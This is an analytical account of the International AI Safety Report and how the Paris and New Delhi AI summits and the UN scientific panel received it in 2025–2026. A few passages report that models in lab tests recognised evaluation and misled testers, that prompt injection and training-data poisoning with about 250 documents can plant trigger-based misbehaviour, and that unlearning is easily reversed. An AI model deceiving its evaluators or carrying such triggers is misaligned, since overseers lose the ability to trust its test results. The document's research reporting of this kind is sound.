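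Others suspected that Britain wanted to stay close to Washington. Michael Birtwistle of the Ada Lovelace Institute found it hard to pinpoint what in the declaration the government disagreed with. UKAI, a trade body for British AI businesses, welcomed the refusal partly because it left room to work with American partners. The summit took place while Trump was imposing tariffs on steel and aluminium, and Britain hoped to stay on good terms with him. A Downing Street spokesperson denied any American influence, saying, "This isn't about the US, this is about our own national interest".

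A text's weakness is normally a poor reason not to sign it, since signing would not have stopped Britain from doing more on its own. Britain had also signed declarations in 2023 and 2024 that left hard questions open. Its stated reason may have been sincere but incomplete. Only the records of the negotiations could settle this, especially any British proposals to strengthen the security wording. If Britain asked for stronger wording and France refused, Britain's stated reason would be much more convincing.

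### Did either government dispute the findings?

Neither government challenged any of the report's findings in its public explanations. It would have been hard for Britain to do so, because its minister had praised the report as a landmark two weeks earlier. Vance spoke for about fifteen minutes without mentioning the report, and he acknowledged that not all concerns about safety "go out the window".

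Vance came closest to a factual disagreement with the report when he talked about work. He said that AI "will never replace human beings" and that almost all of its most immediate uses would supplement American workers instead of replacing them. The report describes this as an open question on which economists disagree, so a delegate who had read it could have pointed out that Vance was presenting one side of the debate as certain.

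The two governments may not have accepted the findings. Nobody in Paris asked them to, because France proposed no sentence about the report. In the climate talks, Saudi Arabia and the United States had to say openly that they would not welcome a scientific report, which put their position on record. The French hosts avoided such an argument by leaving Bengio's report out of the Statement, but this meant that governments that might have resisted its conclusions never had to explain why.

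### Was the report sidelined?

Campos and Touzet write that the French summit "sidelined" the scientists behind the report. Torchio finds it telling that the final declaration contained no substantial commitments to AI safety even though the full report had just come out. Shortly afterwards, Alistair Knott, a New Zealand computer scientist, prepared slides titled *A summary of what's in the 2025 International AI Safety Report*. He wrote in them that the report was meant to inform discussion at the summit, but "that didn't happen!"

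There are reasons to doubt this judgement. A summit declaration need not cite the reports that informed it, and officials may have read the report before they came. According to Caroli, Bengio was everywhere at the side events, and several of these dealt with loss of human control. Campos and Touzet also saw progress in technical and governance research at the side events. The Statement covers jobs, energy, market concentration and unequal access, all of which have sections in the report.

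None of this shows that the report influenced the Statement, which would probably have read the same without it. France had prepared its themes before the report came out, and the Statement contains none of the report's distinctive terms, such as "general-purpose AI", "marginal risk" or "evidence dilemma". The side events are better evidence of influence, but mostly on people who already worked on AI safety. Caroli describes almost separate summits, one for industry and investors and one for everyone else.

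Caroli takes China's announcement of a new counterpart to the AI safety institutes as a sign that some governments were listening. They may have been, but the report was only two weeks old, so China can hardly have created the body in response to it.

"Sidelined" therefore fairly describes what happened to the report in the main hall and in the official text. Its late publication is only a partial excuse. Twelve days was too short for a hundred delegations to study more than 200 pages, but the official text could have acknowledged the report in a sentence without much study. France's own minister had written in the foreword that the report would lay the foundation for the summit's discussions.

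Governments continued to use the report after the Paris summit. Australia's Department of Industry, Science and Resources posted a page describing the UK-published report as information to support policymaking, and was still updating the page in June 2026. The department also published the *Second key update*, a summary of newer evidence from Bengio's team, which warns that outsiders struggle to verify what companies promise in their safety frameworks. California's expert group on frontier AI also drew on the report. The next edition came out in time to inform the February 2026 summit in India, according to PR Newswire's *2026 International AI Safety Report Charts Rapid Changes and Emerging Risks* (2026).

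Publishing a report and nominating experts for the next edition are weak ways to use it, since neither obliges a government to change a policy. But they show that Bengio's team could continue its work after the summit ignored it and left it out of the Paris Statement.

The report's findings had little effect on what happened in Paris. As host, France decided which subjects leaders would discuss, and each government then signed or refused according to its own interests. The ozone treaty keeps science on the agenda by requiring regular assessments, but AI summits have no such rule, so each new host can decide how much attention to give the report, if any. A similar rule might have ensured that leaders discussed the report in Paris, but it probably would not have persuaded the United States to sign. The administration's known objections were to regulation, multilateralism and the language of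 inclusion, and no finding about the risks of AI could have answered them.

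## New Delhi 2026: keeping a report current as AI changes

Bengio had to add a note on OpenAI's o3 to the January 2025 edition because the model appeared after his writers had finished the main text. AI kept changing quickly during 2025, so his team published two short "key updates" that autumn. The second full edition followed on 3 February 2026, thirteen days before India opened the fourth AI summit in New Delhi.

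### Two updates in six weeks

The First Key Update came out on 15 October 2025. Bengio explains in the foreword that AI can change significantly within months, sometimes weeks, so a yearly report cannot keep pace. *AI is advancing far faster than our annual report can track* (Bengio, Clare and Prunkl, 2025) gives reasoning models as an example. These models, which work through a problem in steps, were new in January, and their implications were uncertain. By October, millions of people used them every day.

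The table shows how far the leading models had moved, using figures from the update and from the article by its three lead authors.

| Test | Around the start of 2025 | By autumn 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Humanity's Last Exam, expert-written questions from over 100 fields | About 5% correct | About 25% |
| FrontierMath, problems that take experts hours or days | About 10% correct | About 25% |
| SWE-bench Verified, real software engineering problems | About 40% solved | Over 60% |
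| Length of software task that the best systems complete half the time, measured in human working time | About 40 minutes | Over two hours |

Developers made many of the biggest gains by training models further after the initial stage and letting them compute longer for each answer. Legal thresholds for training computation miss this kind of progress.

The writers interpreted the scores cautiously. One analysis found signs that models had memorised parts of SWE-bench Verified. In a simulated small software firm, the best agents completed only 30% of 175 office tasks. In a controlled study, 16 experienced programmers took 19% longer to finish their work when they used AI tools.

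The update changed the assessment of biological risk more than that of any other risk. Since January, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had all released models with extra safeguards as a precaution. In one study, language models were better at troubleshooting virology experiments than 94% of the experts tested. Laboratory studies had also found that some models recognised when they were being tested and misled the people running the test.

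The UK government published the Second Key Update, which covered safeguards, on 25 November. The update reported some progress since January. Developers' figures showed that prompt injection, in which an attacker feeds a model inputs designed to get around its safeguards, was slowly becoming less successful. But an attacker with ten attempts still succeeded about half the time. An attacker could also make a model misbehave in response to particular prompts by slipping as few as 250 malicious documents into its training data.

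The writers also found that models anyone can download were less than a year behind the best closed ones. Researchers had tried to make such models "unlearn" dangerous knowledge, but further training on fewer than 100 examples could reverse this. A safeguard that only the leading companies apply may therefore protect society for less than a year before a downloadable model has similar abilities. Removing dangerous material from the training data looked more promising, though it is hard to find all of it in such large datasets.

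### What the 2026 edition found

Three questions guide the 220-page second full edition: what general-purpose AI can do and how that might change; what emerging risks it poses; and how people can manage those risks and how well the methods work. Bengio and colleagues define emerging risks as those that arise at the frontier of AI capabilities.

The 2026 report considers the evidence of harm strongest for AI-generated media and cyberattacks. Criminals already use AI for scams, blackmail and fake sexual images, although nobody has systematic data on how often. Criminal groups and attackers linked to states also use AI in their cyber operations. In one competition, an AI system found 77% of the flaws the organisers had planted in software. It remains unclear whether attackers or defenders will gain more from AI.

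The evidence on manipulation comes mostly from experiments, which show that AI-written text can change people's beliefs as effectively as human writing. On biological weapons, models can give expert-level laboratory instructions, but it is unclear how much the difficulty of getting and handling materials still stops people. Loss of control is the most speculative of these risks. According to the report, current systems lack the necessary abilities but are improving in relevant ones, such as working autonomously. Evidence on risks like this has to come from laboratory studies, modelling and theory.

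The 2026 report's findings on safeguards are similar to those of the November update. Attacks have become harder, but users can still sometimes get harmful answers by rephrasing a request or splitting it into small steps. Some safeguards are expected to fail, so the report adds a section on how society can absorb the damage, for example by protecting critical infrastructure.

The report presents four scenarios for AI up to 2030, developed with the OECD. Progress could stall, slow down, continue or accelerate, and the report describes all four as plausible. If progress stalls, AI in 2030 would still need substantial human help with tasks that take people hours, whereas if it accelerates, AI would match or surpass people at most intellectual work. This wide range is honest, but it doesn't tell ministers which future to plan for, so they have to prepare for several.

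### Did the United States back it?

Twenty-nine governments nominated members of the advisory panel, along with the UN, the EU and the OECD, as Bengio, Clare and Prunkl (2026), in *International AI Safety Report 2026*, confirm. The governments are:

- **Europe:** Britain, France, Germany, Ireland, Italy, the Netherlands, Spain, Switzerland and Ukraine
- **Asia and the Pacific:** Australia, China, India, Indonesia, Japan, New Zealand, the Philippines, Singapore and South Korea
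- **The Middle East:** Israel, Saudi Arabia, Türkiye and the United Arab Emirates
- **The Americas:** Brazil, Canada, Chile and Mexico
- **Africa:** Kenya, Nigeria and Rwanda

The United States appears not to have backed this edition. Bengio confirmed reports of this at publication, saying that American officials had commented on earlier versions but declined to sign the final one. The panel's size fits his account, because both key updates mention 30 countries and the full edition has 29. The American government has not explained its decision. It may have disliked the content or been withdrawing from international bodies in general.

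The US refusal had little effect on the text, since the Americans had already given their comments and panel members had no power to change the wording. It does more harm to the report's standing as a shared account of the facts. Delegates can no longer say that the United States, home to most of the leading developers, endorses the same findings as China.

### How old was the evidence by the summit?

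Bengio's team used research published before December 2025, and the summit opened about two and a half months later, on 16 February 2026. The length of the tasks AI can complete is one measure of how much it changed in between. Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) in May 2026 and Anthropic in June both estimated that this length doubles about every four months. At that rate, it grows about 1.5-fold in two and a half months (2^(2.5/4)) and nearly sixfold in the ten months from the cutoff to late September 2026 (2^(10/4)).

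The result depends heavily on the doubling time. The 2026 edition uses seven months. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* gives two estimates for hacking tasks alone, one from November 2025 and one from February 2026.

| Assumed doubling time | Growth by 16 February | Growth by late September |
|---|---|---|
| 4 months (AISI, May 2026; Anthropic, June 2026) | 1.5-fold | 5.7-fold |
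| 4.7 months (AISI, hacking tasks, February 2026) | 1.4-fold | 4.4-fold |
| 7 months (2026 edition) | 1.3-fold | 2.7-fold |
| 8 months (AISI, hacking tasks, November 2025) | 1.2-fold | 2.4-fold |

All of these figures are extrapolations that assume a past trend continued, and a task twice as long is not twice as dangerous. Measurement is also unreliable at the top of the range. In May 2026, METR, which runs the best-known test of this kind, could say only that Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview managed tasks of at least 16 hours, because it considers longer measurements unreliable with its current tasks.

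The calculation suggests that delegates in New Delhi had a slightly dated but still useful report. Anyone who relied on it in September had a much bigger problem. The early cut-off was only part of the cause, because the October figures already pointed to faster growth. They showed a rise from 18 minutes to over two hours within a year, which implies a doubling at least every four and a half months. The seven-month doubling time in the full edition is an average over six years, so it hides any recent acceleration.

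### What 2026 overtook

The clearest example of an outdated finding concerns cyberattacks. In October 2025, Bengio's team wrote that AI systems still had significant weaknesses in carrying out a full attack without human guidance. By May 2026, Claude Mythos Preview had become the first model to complete a simulated 32-step attack on a company's network from start to finish, according to Computing's *Claude Mythos Preview shows “unprecedented” attack capability, warns AI Safety Institute*. AISI ran this test in a controlled environment, so the result does not prove that the model could successfully attack a well-defended company. But officials could no longer assume that a serious attack needs a skilled person at every stage.

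AI also passed the report's limit on task length. The 2026 edition put that limit at just over two hours for a 50% success rate, and METR later measured at least 16 hours for Mythos Preview. The two figures are not strictly comparable, because METR has since revised its tasks. Bengio and colleagues had also listed multi-day projects among the things that most experts agreed AI could not do independently. Sixteen hours is two working days, so this limit was at least in doubt within months, although few employers would leave a system unsupervised if it failed half the time.

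Other findings lasted better, including that capability gains increasingly come from work done after a model's initial training. Security Boulevard's *Beyond Moore's Law* (2026) reports that AISI later found that a newer version of Mythos Preview solved a simulated attack called "Cooling Tower" that the previous version could not. A government that checks for new dangers only when a company announces a new model could miss a change like this.

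The finding that most risk management is voluntary also held, and companies' promises may have become weaker. In July, Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) covered a survey of companies' safety practices by physicist Max Tegmark's institute. In a dispute about values as much as evidence, Mistral, a French developer of downloadable models, objected that the survey penalised open-source work. It argued that independent scrutiny of open models is a check on the few companies that otherwise decide in private what is safe.

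Statements about what AI cannot yet do went out of date fastest. Explanations of why tests mislead, or why a published model is hard to control, remained useful for longer. A reader of an old edition should therefore trust its explanations more than its statements about what AI cannot do.

### Shorter, rolling or less specific?

Shorter reports gave policymakers new figures sooner, but those figures were not much fresher at publication than the full edition's. The First Key Update came out in mid-October, and its latest figures describe models available in August. The full edition came out in early February, and its charts run to November. The delay was roughly two months in both cases. The update reached policymakers eight and a half months after the January edition, so they did not have to wait a year for new figures.

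Short reports also leave more out. The first update has no section on AI-generated scams. It lists 18 writers and the second lists 13, compared with 33 for the full edition. Officials who wanted full coverage had to read three documents in less than four months. That is feasible for a large ministry, but officials in a small one may stop reading.

Another remedy is a rolling report that the writers revise online as evidence arrives. Bengio and colleagues call existing reviews of AI capabilities, including their own, "static snapshots" and say that none is both comprehensive and continuously updated. But panel members from 29 countries, companies and civil society groups cannot comment on a text that changes every week, so a rolling report, though more current, would have less claim to represent their views. Governments, which had argued at Katowice over a finished report, would also hesitate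 to endorse one whose findings might change the next month.

The writers could also describe trends instead of particular models. "The length of tasks models can complete doubles every few months" stays true for longer than "the best model can complete two-hour tasks". But trends can also go out of date quickly. AISI cut its estimate of the doubling time for hacking tasks from 8 months to 4.7 months within a single winter, and then two new models, Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, exceeded both trends. The institute says it is unclear whether this is a new, faster trend. Its estimates also depend on test conditions. Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections* notes that the February figure applies to an 80% success rate and a fixed limit on how much text a model may process.

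Trends also fail to predict sudden jumps. For example, models became much better at adding large numbers as soon as researchers prompted them to work step by step. And an official deciding whether a particular model is safe enough for hospitals needs to know about that model rather than the average trend across the field.

An annual report combined with a short update at the summit would probably work best. The annual edition could keep the explanations and the findings on safeguards, which need careful review and last longer. It could also date each capability figure and show the trend it belongs to. The chair could publish a page or two in the week of the summit listing what has changed, much as Bengio did for o3. Only the chair's authority would back this note, but readers could judge it against the full report.

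### A declaration without the word "safety"

In Transformer's *Yoshua Bengio* (2026), an interview on the day the report came out, Bengio said he did not expect international treaties from New Delhi, but he thought such events help governments coordinate informally. He also said that AI was advancing much faster than people's ability to manage its risks, and that it was up to policymakers to act.

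The India AI Impact Summit ran from 16 to 21 February, according to Global Government Forum's *Declaration on leveraging AI ‘for growth and good’ endorsed at global summit* (2026). Participants in the AI Impact Summit (2026) agreed on a declaration with seven pillars, which they call chakras. The pillars cover access to AI resources, economic growth, secure and trusted AI, science, social empowerment, skills, and energy efficiency.

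An Indian embassy's website lists 87 countries, the EU and the International Fund for Agricultural Development, a UN agency, as endorsers of the New Delhi Declaration. The countries include the United States, Britain, China, Russia, Ukraine, Iran and Israel. Other counts differ, partly because countries joined late. *India-AI Impact Summit concludes with adoption of New Delhi Declaration* (2026), from the public broadcaster's News On AIR, gives 88 endorsers, while Vikaspedia's *New Delhi Declaration on AI Impact* gives 91.

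The declaration does not use the words "safety" or "risk". It comes closest to the subject in the pillar on secure and trusted AI, where governments say that understanding "potential security aspects remains important" and recognise the value of technical solutions, suitable policies and "industry-led voluntary measures". The word "voluntary" appears ten times in the declaration. Governments also recognise a Trusted AI Commons, a shared collection of tools, tests and good practice that countries can use if they wish.

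Scientific evidence about AI is almost absent too. The science pillar is about using AI to do research, not research on AI. The "shared understanding" that governments promise to foster is about how AI can serve humanity. They mention neither Bengio's report nor any other assessment.

India's IT minister, Ashwini Vaishnaw, wrote one of the report's forewords, in which he called safety and security "critical priorities". He highlighted thresholds for dangerous capabilities and companies' promises to act if a model crosses them. After the summit, he instead emphasised to reporters that everyone had accepted the goal of spreading AI resources across society, according to The Week's *88 countries organisations adopt New Delhi Declaration* (2026). A French minister had also praised the report in a foreword before France left it out of the Paris Statement, so a host's foreword is a poor guide to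 what its summit will adopt.

The report came too late to shape the declaration. The Council of the EU's *AI Impact Summit Declaration (New Delhi, 18-19 February 2026)* (2026) is a revised draft circulated in Brussels on 10 February, a week after the report's publication and six days before the summit opened. Apart from small corrections and the missing list of endorsers, its wording matches the final text. Negotiators had therefore settled what their leaders would endorse before anyone could discuss the findings in New Delhi. Some governments had seen earlier drafts of it through their panel members, but none of the report's distinctive terms appear in the declaration.

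### Did more signatures mean weaker content?

The declarations became broader and said less about danger at each of these summits:

| Summit | Countries | Strongest language on risk |
|---|---|---|
| Bletchley Park, 2023 | 28 | "Serious, even catastrophic, harm" |
| Paris, 2025 | 58 | "Risks of AI to information integrity" |
| New Delhi, 2026 | 87 | "Potential security aspects" |

Part of the explanation is that a larger group can agree only on less. Of the 87 countries, 60 had not nominated anyone to the report's panel, and many of them have more to gain from affordable access to AI than from tests of American models. For them the declaration is arguably stronger than Bletchley's, because it gives them a charter on access, a platform for copying successful projects and a network of scientific institutions, even though all three are voluntary.

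But 26 of the 28 countries that agreed to the Bletchley Declaration also endorsed the New Delhi declaration, and only Nigeria and Türkiye are missing from the embassy's list. As in Paris, the summit's size did not force those 26 to drop the subject altogether. The other 61 endorsers might have refused a sentence on it, but there is no public record that anyone proposed one.

The American signature probably required larger concessions. *There is a global consensus for AI safety despite Paris Summit backlash* (Davies, 2025) recalls that the United States refused to sign the Paris text, which called for AI to be "open, inclusive, transparent, ethical, safe, secure, and trustworthy". The New Delhi text keeps "secure" and "trustworthy" but drops "ethical" and "safe". It also adds respect for national sovereignty and leaves regulation to each country, which fits the position Vance set out in Paris.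 Without records of the negotiations, nobody can say whether India chose this wording to bring the Americans back.

Britain's signature is harder to reconcile with its complaints in Paris about governance and national security. The New Delhi declaration is no stronger on governance and has only a few general words on security, yet Britain endorsed it alongside the United States. The reasons Britain gave in Paris therefore look less complete, and the suspicion that it preferred to stay close to Washington looks more plausible.

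## The United Nations panel on AI and the Geneva dialogue of July 2026

In February 2026, days before the New Delhi summit opened, the UN General Assembly appointed 40 experts to the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, which would write a second international assessment of AI. The panel published a preliminary report on 1 July and presented it to governments in Geneva the following week, at the first Global Dialogue on AI Governance. Its co-chairs are the Filipino journalist Maria Ressa and Yoshua Bengio, who also chairs the International AI Safety Report.

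### Why governments wanted a second body

Most countries have no part in the International AI Safety Report. Twenty-nine governments nominated someone to review its 2026 edition, while the UN has 193 members. When the UN General Assembly created the panel in August 2025, Iraq's delegate spoke for the Group of 77 and China, a bloc of developing countries. According to the United Nations' *General Assembly Takes Action on Drafts on Security Council Equitable Representation*, he wanted these countries fully included in shaping AI governance. He also pressed for capacity-building, which means helping countries get the computing power, skills and institutions they need to use and regulate AI.

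Rein Tammsaar, Estonia's UN ambassador, said in an interview published by allAfrica as *Global Push for AI Governance Amid Warnings of 'Catastrophic Harm'* that developing countries fear falling so far behind that they may never catch up. A report on frontier risks does little for governments with these concerns. The panel's remit is wider, covering AI's opportunities and impacts as well as its risks. That breadth also addresses the complaint by Ireland's nominee that Bengio's interim report was too negative and left out too much.

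A UN body could also guarantee that governments would hear from the scientists. France and India left the International AI Safety Report out of their summit declarations, and no rule required them to discuss it. At the UN, governments agreed to a rule that the panel must present its report at every annual Dialogue.

The idea came from an advisory body to the UN Secretary-General, António Guterres, according to Leila Minkara of the UN Information Center in Washington. Governments adopted it in the Global Digital Compact of September 2024, and the signatories of the Paris Statement reaffirmed it five months later.

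### What resolution 79/325 provides

Governments set the panel's terms in UN General Assembly resolution 79/325 of 26 August 2025, *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning*. The governments asked for one "policy-relevant but non‑prescriptive" report a year that synthesises existing research. The panel can also issue shorter briefs, as it did in September 2026. It can report, for example, that nobody has a reliable way to test AI agents, but it cannot tell governments to license them. It must also leave out military uses of AI.

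The Dialogue lasts up to two days a year and alternates between Geneva and New York. Its two co-chairs, one from a developed country and one from a developing country, write a summary of each meeting. In 2027 the co-chairs must also consult governments and try to agree on "common understandings", which will inform a review of the Global Digital Compact. That will be the first time governments negotiate a text in this process. During the same review, the Assembly may decide whether the panel and the Dialogue continue.

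The resolution provides no new money, so the UN must support the panel from existing resources and voluntary donations, which donors have to make public. Guterres opened the launch of the preliminary report by talking about the UN's budget crisis.

Governments argued hardest about their own role in the panel. Tony Oweke, who negotiated for the developing countries, writes for the Council on Foreign Relations that his bloc wanted governments to give the panel some administrative guidance and have more say in nominations. Richer countries opposed any channel for government influence. Both sides wanted to protect the panel from large technology companies and from UN agencies that compete for work on AI. They could not agree on detailed principles, so the resolution does not specify how the panel should set its own rules. In the climate and biodiversity panels, a meeting of all member governments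 sets the rules.

### How the Assembly chose the members

Guterres launched an open call for candidates with published criteria. More than 2,600 people applied or were nominated, and three UN bodies reviewed them: the International Telecommunication Union, UNESCO and the UN's digital office. Guterres then recommended 40 people for the Assembly to appoint to three-year terms. No more than two could share a nationality or an employer, and none could work for the UN.

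The members come from 37 countries, with two each from China, Germany and the United States and one from each of the others. By region, there are 12 Europeans, 12 members from Asia and the Middle East, eight Africans, four from Latin America and the Caribbean, three North Americans and one Australian. The 2026 International AI Safety Report has a much narrower spread and lists no writer with an employer in Africa, Latin America or India. This comparison slightly favours the panel, because it counts panel members by nationality and the report's writers by employer, and some panel members may work abroad.

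The Assembly held a recorded vote on the list at the request of the United States. According to the United Nations' *General Assembly Appoints Artificial Intelligence Panel, Names Joint Inspection Unit Members*, 117 countries voted in favour, the United States and Paraguay voted against, and Tunisia and Ukraine abstained. The remaining 72 members did not vote. China, Russia and American allies supported the list.

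The American delegate called the panel and the Dialogue "a significant overreach of the UN's mandate and competence". She wanted the UN to focus on peace, human rights and humanitarian aid rather than try to "regulate or stifle" technologies that will decide economic and strategic competition. According to the Philippine Inquirer, she said that "we will not cede authority over AI to international bodies" that authoritarian governments may influence. She also criticised "the nontransparent way" the UN had chosen the members.

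The United States had let the resolution pass by consensus six months earlier, at a meeting where it demanded a recorded vote on a different text. The same administration was in office both times, so a change of president cannot explain the shift, although it could largely explain the one in Paris. In February the United States objected to the panel "as currently constituted", which suggests that it objected to the membership, though it also objected to the Dialogue.

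The panel cannot regulate anything and may not prescribe policy, so the charge of overreach is a weak argument against it. The charge makes more sense as a worry about what governments might negotiate in 2027. The complaint about transparency is stronger, because the resolution does not require anyone to explain why these 40 candidates were chosen over more than 2,500 others, and delegates voted on the whole list at once.

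Ukraine supported the panel but had "serious reservations" about the expert nominated by Russia. Its delegate alleged that the expert had close links to Russian institutions, including a leading state-owned bank, and saw a possible conflict of interest. Members must disclose such conflicts, but the resolution does not require the UN to publish these disclosures, which makes it hard for outsiders to judge an accusation like Ukraine's.

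China's delegate asked the panel to treat capacity-building as a "core issue" and to reflect the needs of countries at different stages of development. Britain's delegate asked the panel's members to agree on how they would write reports, use evidence and handle disagreements, and to publish those procedures.

### Two assessments, one chair

The table compares the panel with the International AI Safety Report.

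| | International AI Safety Report | UN panel |
|---|---|---|
| Founder | Britain, backed by the countries at Bletchley Park | UN General Assembly |
| Who chooses the authors | Bengio, as chair | The Assembly, from the Secretary-General's list |
| Who decides the wording | Bengio and his writers | The 40 members, by "broad consensus" |
| Role of governments | Their nominees comment on drafts | They appoint the members and hear up to two updates a year |
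| Scope | Emerging risks at the frontier, since 2026 | Opportunities, risks and impacts outside the military |
| Main audience | Governments at AI summits | All 193 UN members |

The panel and the International AI Safety Report differ most in who settles disagreements. The report's interim edition gives Bengio "ultimate responsibility" for the text. On the panel, he is one of 40 members who must find wording that most of them accept. According to a machine-generated United Nations transcript of the launch, Ressa said that experts from so many backgrounds move towards the centre, and that the most contested findings need the most evidence and negotiation. She called the result "the floor of our concern, not the ceiling".

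Bommasani had warned that consensus can push extreme possibilities out of a report, but the panel still writes that poor risk management "may lead to catastrophic outcomes". Ressa called the report "the minimum we all agree on", which overstates the agreement, because the United Nations' *Preliminary Report of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI* (2026) states in its disclaimer that "no member is expected to endorse every single point".

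Bengio's double role makes it easier to coordinate the two projects and avoid duplication, but it also makes agreement between them less informative. A sceptical minister would have good reason to take a view on loss of control more seriously if two separate groups of scientists had reached it. The other 39 members examined the evidence for themselves, but they worked under a co-chair who had already led three editions of a report on the same subject.

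### What the preliminary report found

The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI met in person for the first time in Madrid in April 2026. Ressa said the members wrote their report in about a month and a half, using figures up to May. They divided it into seven domains:

- AI science and where it may lead
- uses in science, health, education and agriculture
- the economy
- security, systems and the environment
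- human rights, information and democracy
- culture, individual flourishing and child safety
- management, governance and reliability

The panel mainly warns that AI is improving faster than people can measure or govern it. The top score on Humanity's Last Exam, a test written by experts, had risen to 45% from about 25% in autumn 2025. The length of software tasks that leading systems can complete was doubling every four to seven months. The 2026 International AI Safety Report had used a doubling time of seven months, and the panel's range allows for the recent acceleration.

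The report's most striking example is about software security. Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, fixed 20 to 30 security bugs a month in 2025. In April 2026, with help from advanced AI models, it fixed 423. Attackers could use the same ability to find flaws before anyone repairs them. AI companies have therefore limited who can use the models that are best at finding flaws, but each company sets its own threshold for imposing limits, and no outsider verifies it.

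The panel's report gives much more space to inequality between countries than Bengio's other report does. The United States has 75% of the computing power in the 500 largest known AI clusters, and China has 15%. The UN counted 118 countries, mostly in the Global South, that had no part in the main discussions on AI governance. The panel argues that access alone will not close the gap, because a country that relies on foreign models and cloud services may lose practical control over safeguards and standards. Models are also more likely to produce unsafe answers in languages with little training data than in English.

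The benefits depend heavily on how people use the technology. In India, AI helped screen over 600,000 people for an eye disease caused by diabetes, and this prevented blindness because an existing care network could treat those who needed it. In a randomised experiment in Türkiye with nearly a thousand secondary school students, those who used an ordinary chatbot did 48% better during mathematics practice than students without AI, and those who used a tutoring system that gave hints did 127% better. On a later test, the group that had used the ordinary chatbot did worse than the students who had no AI. The hints greatly reduced this harm.

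The United Nations panel also covers the subjects that Bengio and his co-authors dropped from their 2026 edition. It discusses discrimination, surveillance and AI's use of energy and water. It raises copyright more briefly, as an unsettled question for investors and regulators.

### What the panel is unsure about

Economic forecasts differ widely. Cautious estimates put AI's contribution to productivity at under 1% over ten years, while in one scenario of full automation, output rises about tenfold and real wages fall sharply. Evidence on current effects also conflicts. One study found a relative employment decline of roughly 15% among American workers aged 22 to 25 in jobs exposed to AI, but Danish data show almost no effect. The panel attributes the difference to institutions, which is plausible, although the two studies also measured different groups.

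Much of the evidence comes from rich, English-speaking countries, large firms and formal jobs, so the panel warns that policies based on it may not suit the places where most of the world's workers live. It also reports that researchers understand little about the risks that arise when many AI agents interact.

Parts of the report show signs of haste. In the executive summary, the panel writes that over 60% of jobs in 2018 were new compared with 1945. In the economy chapter, the figure is roughly 60%, the comparison is with 1940, and it applies only to the United States. The error is small, but it is in the part most ministers will read. Reviewers with more time would probably have caught it.

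The panel borrows the term "evidence dilemma" from the International AI Safety Report. In the original version, Bengio warned against acting too early as well as too late. The panel mentions only the danger that by the time the evidence exists, it may be too late to decide. It adds that many governments lack the staff to act even on the evidence they have, and it calls the dilemma "serious but not insurmountable". This version favours early action more than the original did, and it is less useful to an official who has to weigh the harm a bad rule could do.

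### Is it really free of policy advice?

At the launch, an Al Jazeera reporter asked why the panel had not recommended an international body to examine new models before release. Bengio answered that recommendations would politicise the panel's work and make it harder to provide evidence. Ressa said the lack of recommendations made the report "usable in Washington and Beijing and Manila".

The report contains a good deal of advice. When discussing chatbots that flatter and mislead vulnerable users, the panel writes that "legal incentives are needed for companies to develop safer systems". It argues that banning minors from all generative AI would conflict with useful applications in education and healthcare. It also suggests that the Global Fund on AI proposed by Guterres may help poorer countries.

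None of this binds anyone, and most of it is mild. But a government that already accuses the UN of wanting to regulate AI could quote these sentences as proof. The panel could avoid this by describing what each option would probably do and leaving out the word "needed".

The people who present the report also go further than its mandate. Guterres said at the launch, "My message to governments is simple: do not wait" (UN News, 2026). He left before the questions, out of respect for the panel's independence. Xinhua's *UN scientific panel releases preliminary report on AI governance* (2026) quotes a press release in which Ressa said "the forces driving AI forward are not the forces that will deliver its benefits", which is a political judgement even if she is right.

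### Two days in Geneva

The Dialogue met on 6 and 7 July with governments, companies, academics and civil society groups. Tammsaar and Egriselda López, El Salvador's UN ambassador, chaired it after six months of consultations and more than 1,500 written submissions. Governments were the only group to rank capacity-building first, while most other groups put safety first, according to IT-Online's *UN calls for safe and inclusive AI that benefits all* (2026). The governments' ranking helps explain why the New Delhi declaration covered access at length and danger only briefly. It also suggests that the panel's chapters on unequal capacity may matter more to many delegations than its warnings about loss of control.

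The panel presented its report as the resolution requires. In a press release republished by EIN Presswire as *UN Global Dialogue opens with urgent call for safe and inclusive AI*, UN officials described the report as a shared evidence base for policy. Guterres said any future agreement must put safety first, especially children's. Annalena Baerbock, the president of the General Assembly, spoke about sexual deepfakes, which overwhelmingly target women and girls. Switzerland's environment minister, Albert Rösti, asked for a process that truly includes groups other than governments, according to Swissinfo's *Swiss minister calls for 'genuinely multi-stakeholder' process in AI governance* (2026).

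These speakers talked about how to govern AI rather than about particular findings. Xinhua's *Global conference calls for building inclusive, beneficial AI governance system* (2026) reports that participants wanted flexible rules, a narrower digital divide, more cooperation on technology and protection for human rights. Delegates could have made these requests without the report's findings.

Xinhua quotes no American or Chinese delegate, so the February meeting is better evidence of both governments' positions. There, the United States rejected the panel and the Dialogue in principle, and China wanted the panel to prioritize capacity-building. Chinese academics have praised the preliminary report too. A commentary from Fudan University in Shanghai says the report's main value is how quickly experts from different countries agreed, and describes it as a template for later work.

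The only formal outcome the resolution provides for in Geneva is the co-chairs' summary, which records a discussion and commits nobody to anything. The meeting was never set up to produce an agreement, although Tammsaar had hoped it would be "AI's San Francisco moment", a reference to the city where governments signed the UN Charter in 1945. No government had to prescribe anything there, or even say whether it accepted the findings, despite Ressa's statement to reporters that "the prescribing happens next week in Geneva".

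### Legitimacy and independence in the first months

Oweke argues that a panel like this must respond to governments' priorities while staying free to publish findings those governments dislike. He warns that institutions lose their authority when they fail to keep this balance.

So far the panel looks fairly independent of governments. No government had to approve the text, and the findings are awkward for several of them. The panel criticises the concentration of AI in American and Chinese hands. It also warns that AI has made it easier to monitor whole populations, but does not name any state that does so.

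Its independence from industry is less certain. Oweke counts four members whose main jobs are at large American technology companies. Four out of 40 members cannot control the text, and the panel needs people who know how companies build these systems. But outsiders cannot tell how much those members influenced the passages about their employers' products. The panel could resolve much of this doubt with little effort by publishing its members' declared interests and, as Britain suggested, its rules.

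With 117 votes in its favour and members from every region, the panel has more formal backing than the International AI Safety Report has ever had. But it lacks the support of the United States, the government that matters most for access to evidence. The panel notes that government experts mainly receive the test data that developers choose to share. The resolution gives the panel no right to company records, and the United States is best placed to make developers disclose more because most of the leading ones are based there. Paraguay's opposition has almost no effect by comparison.

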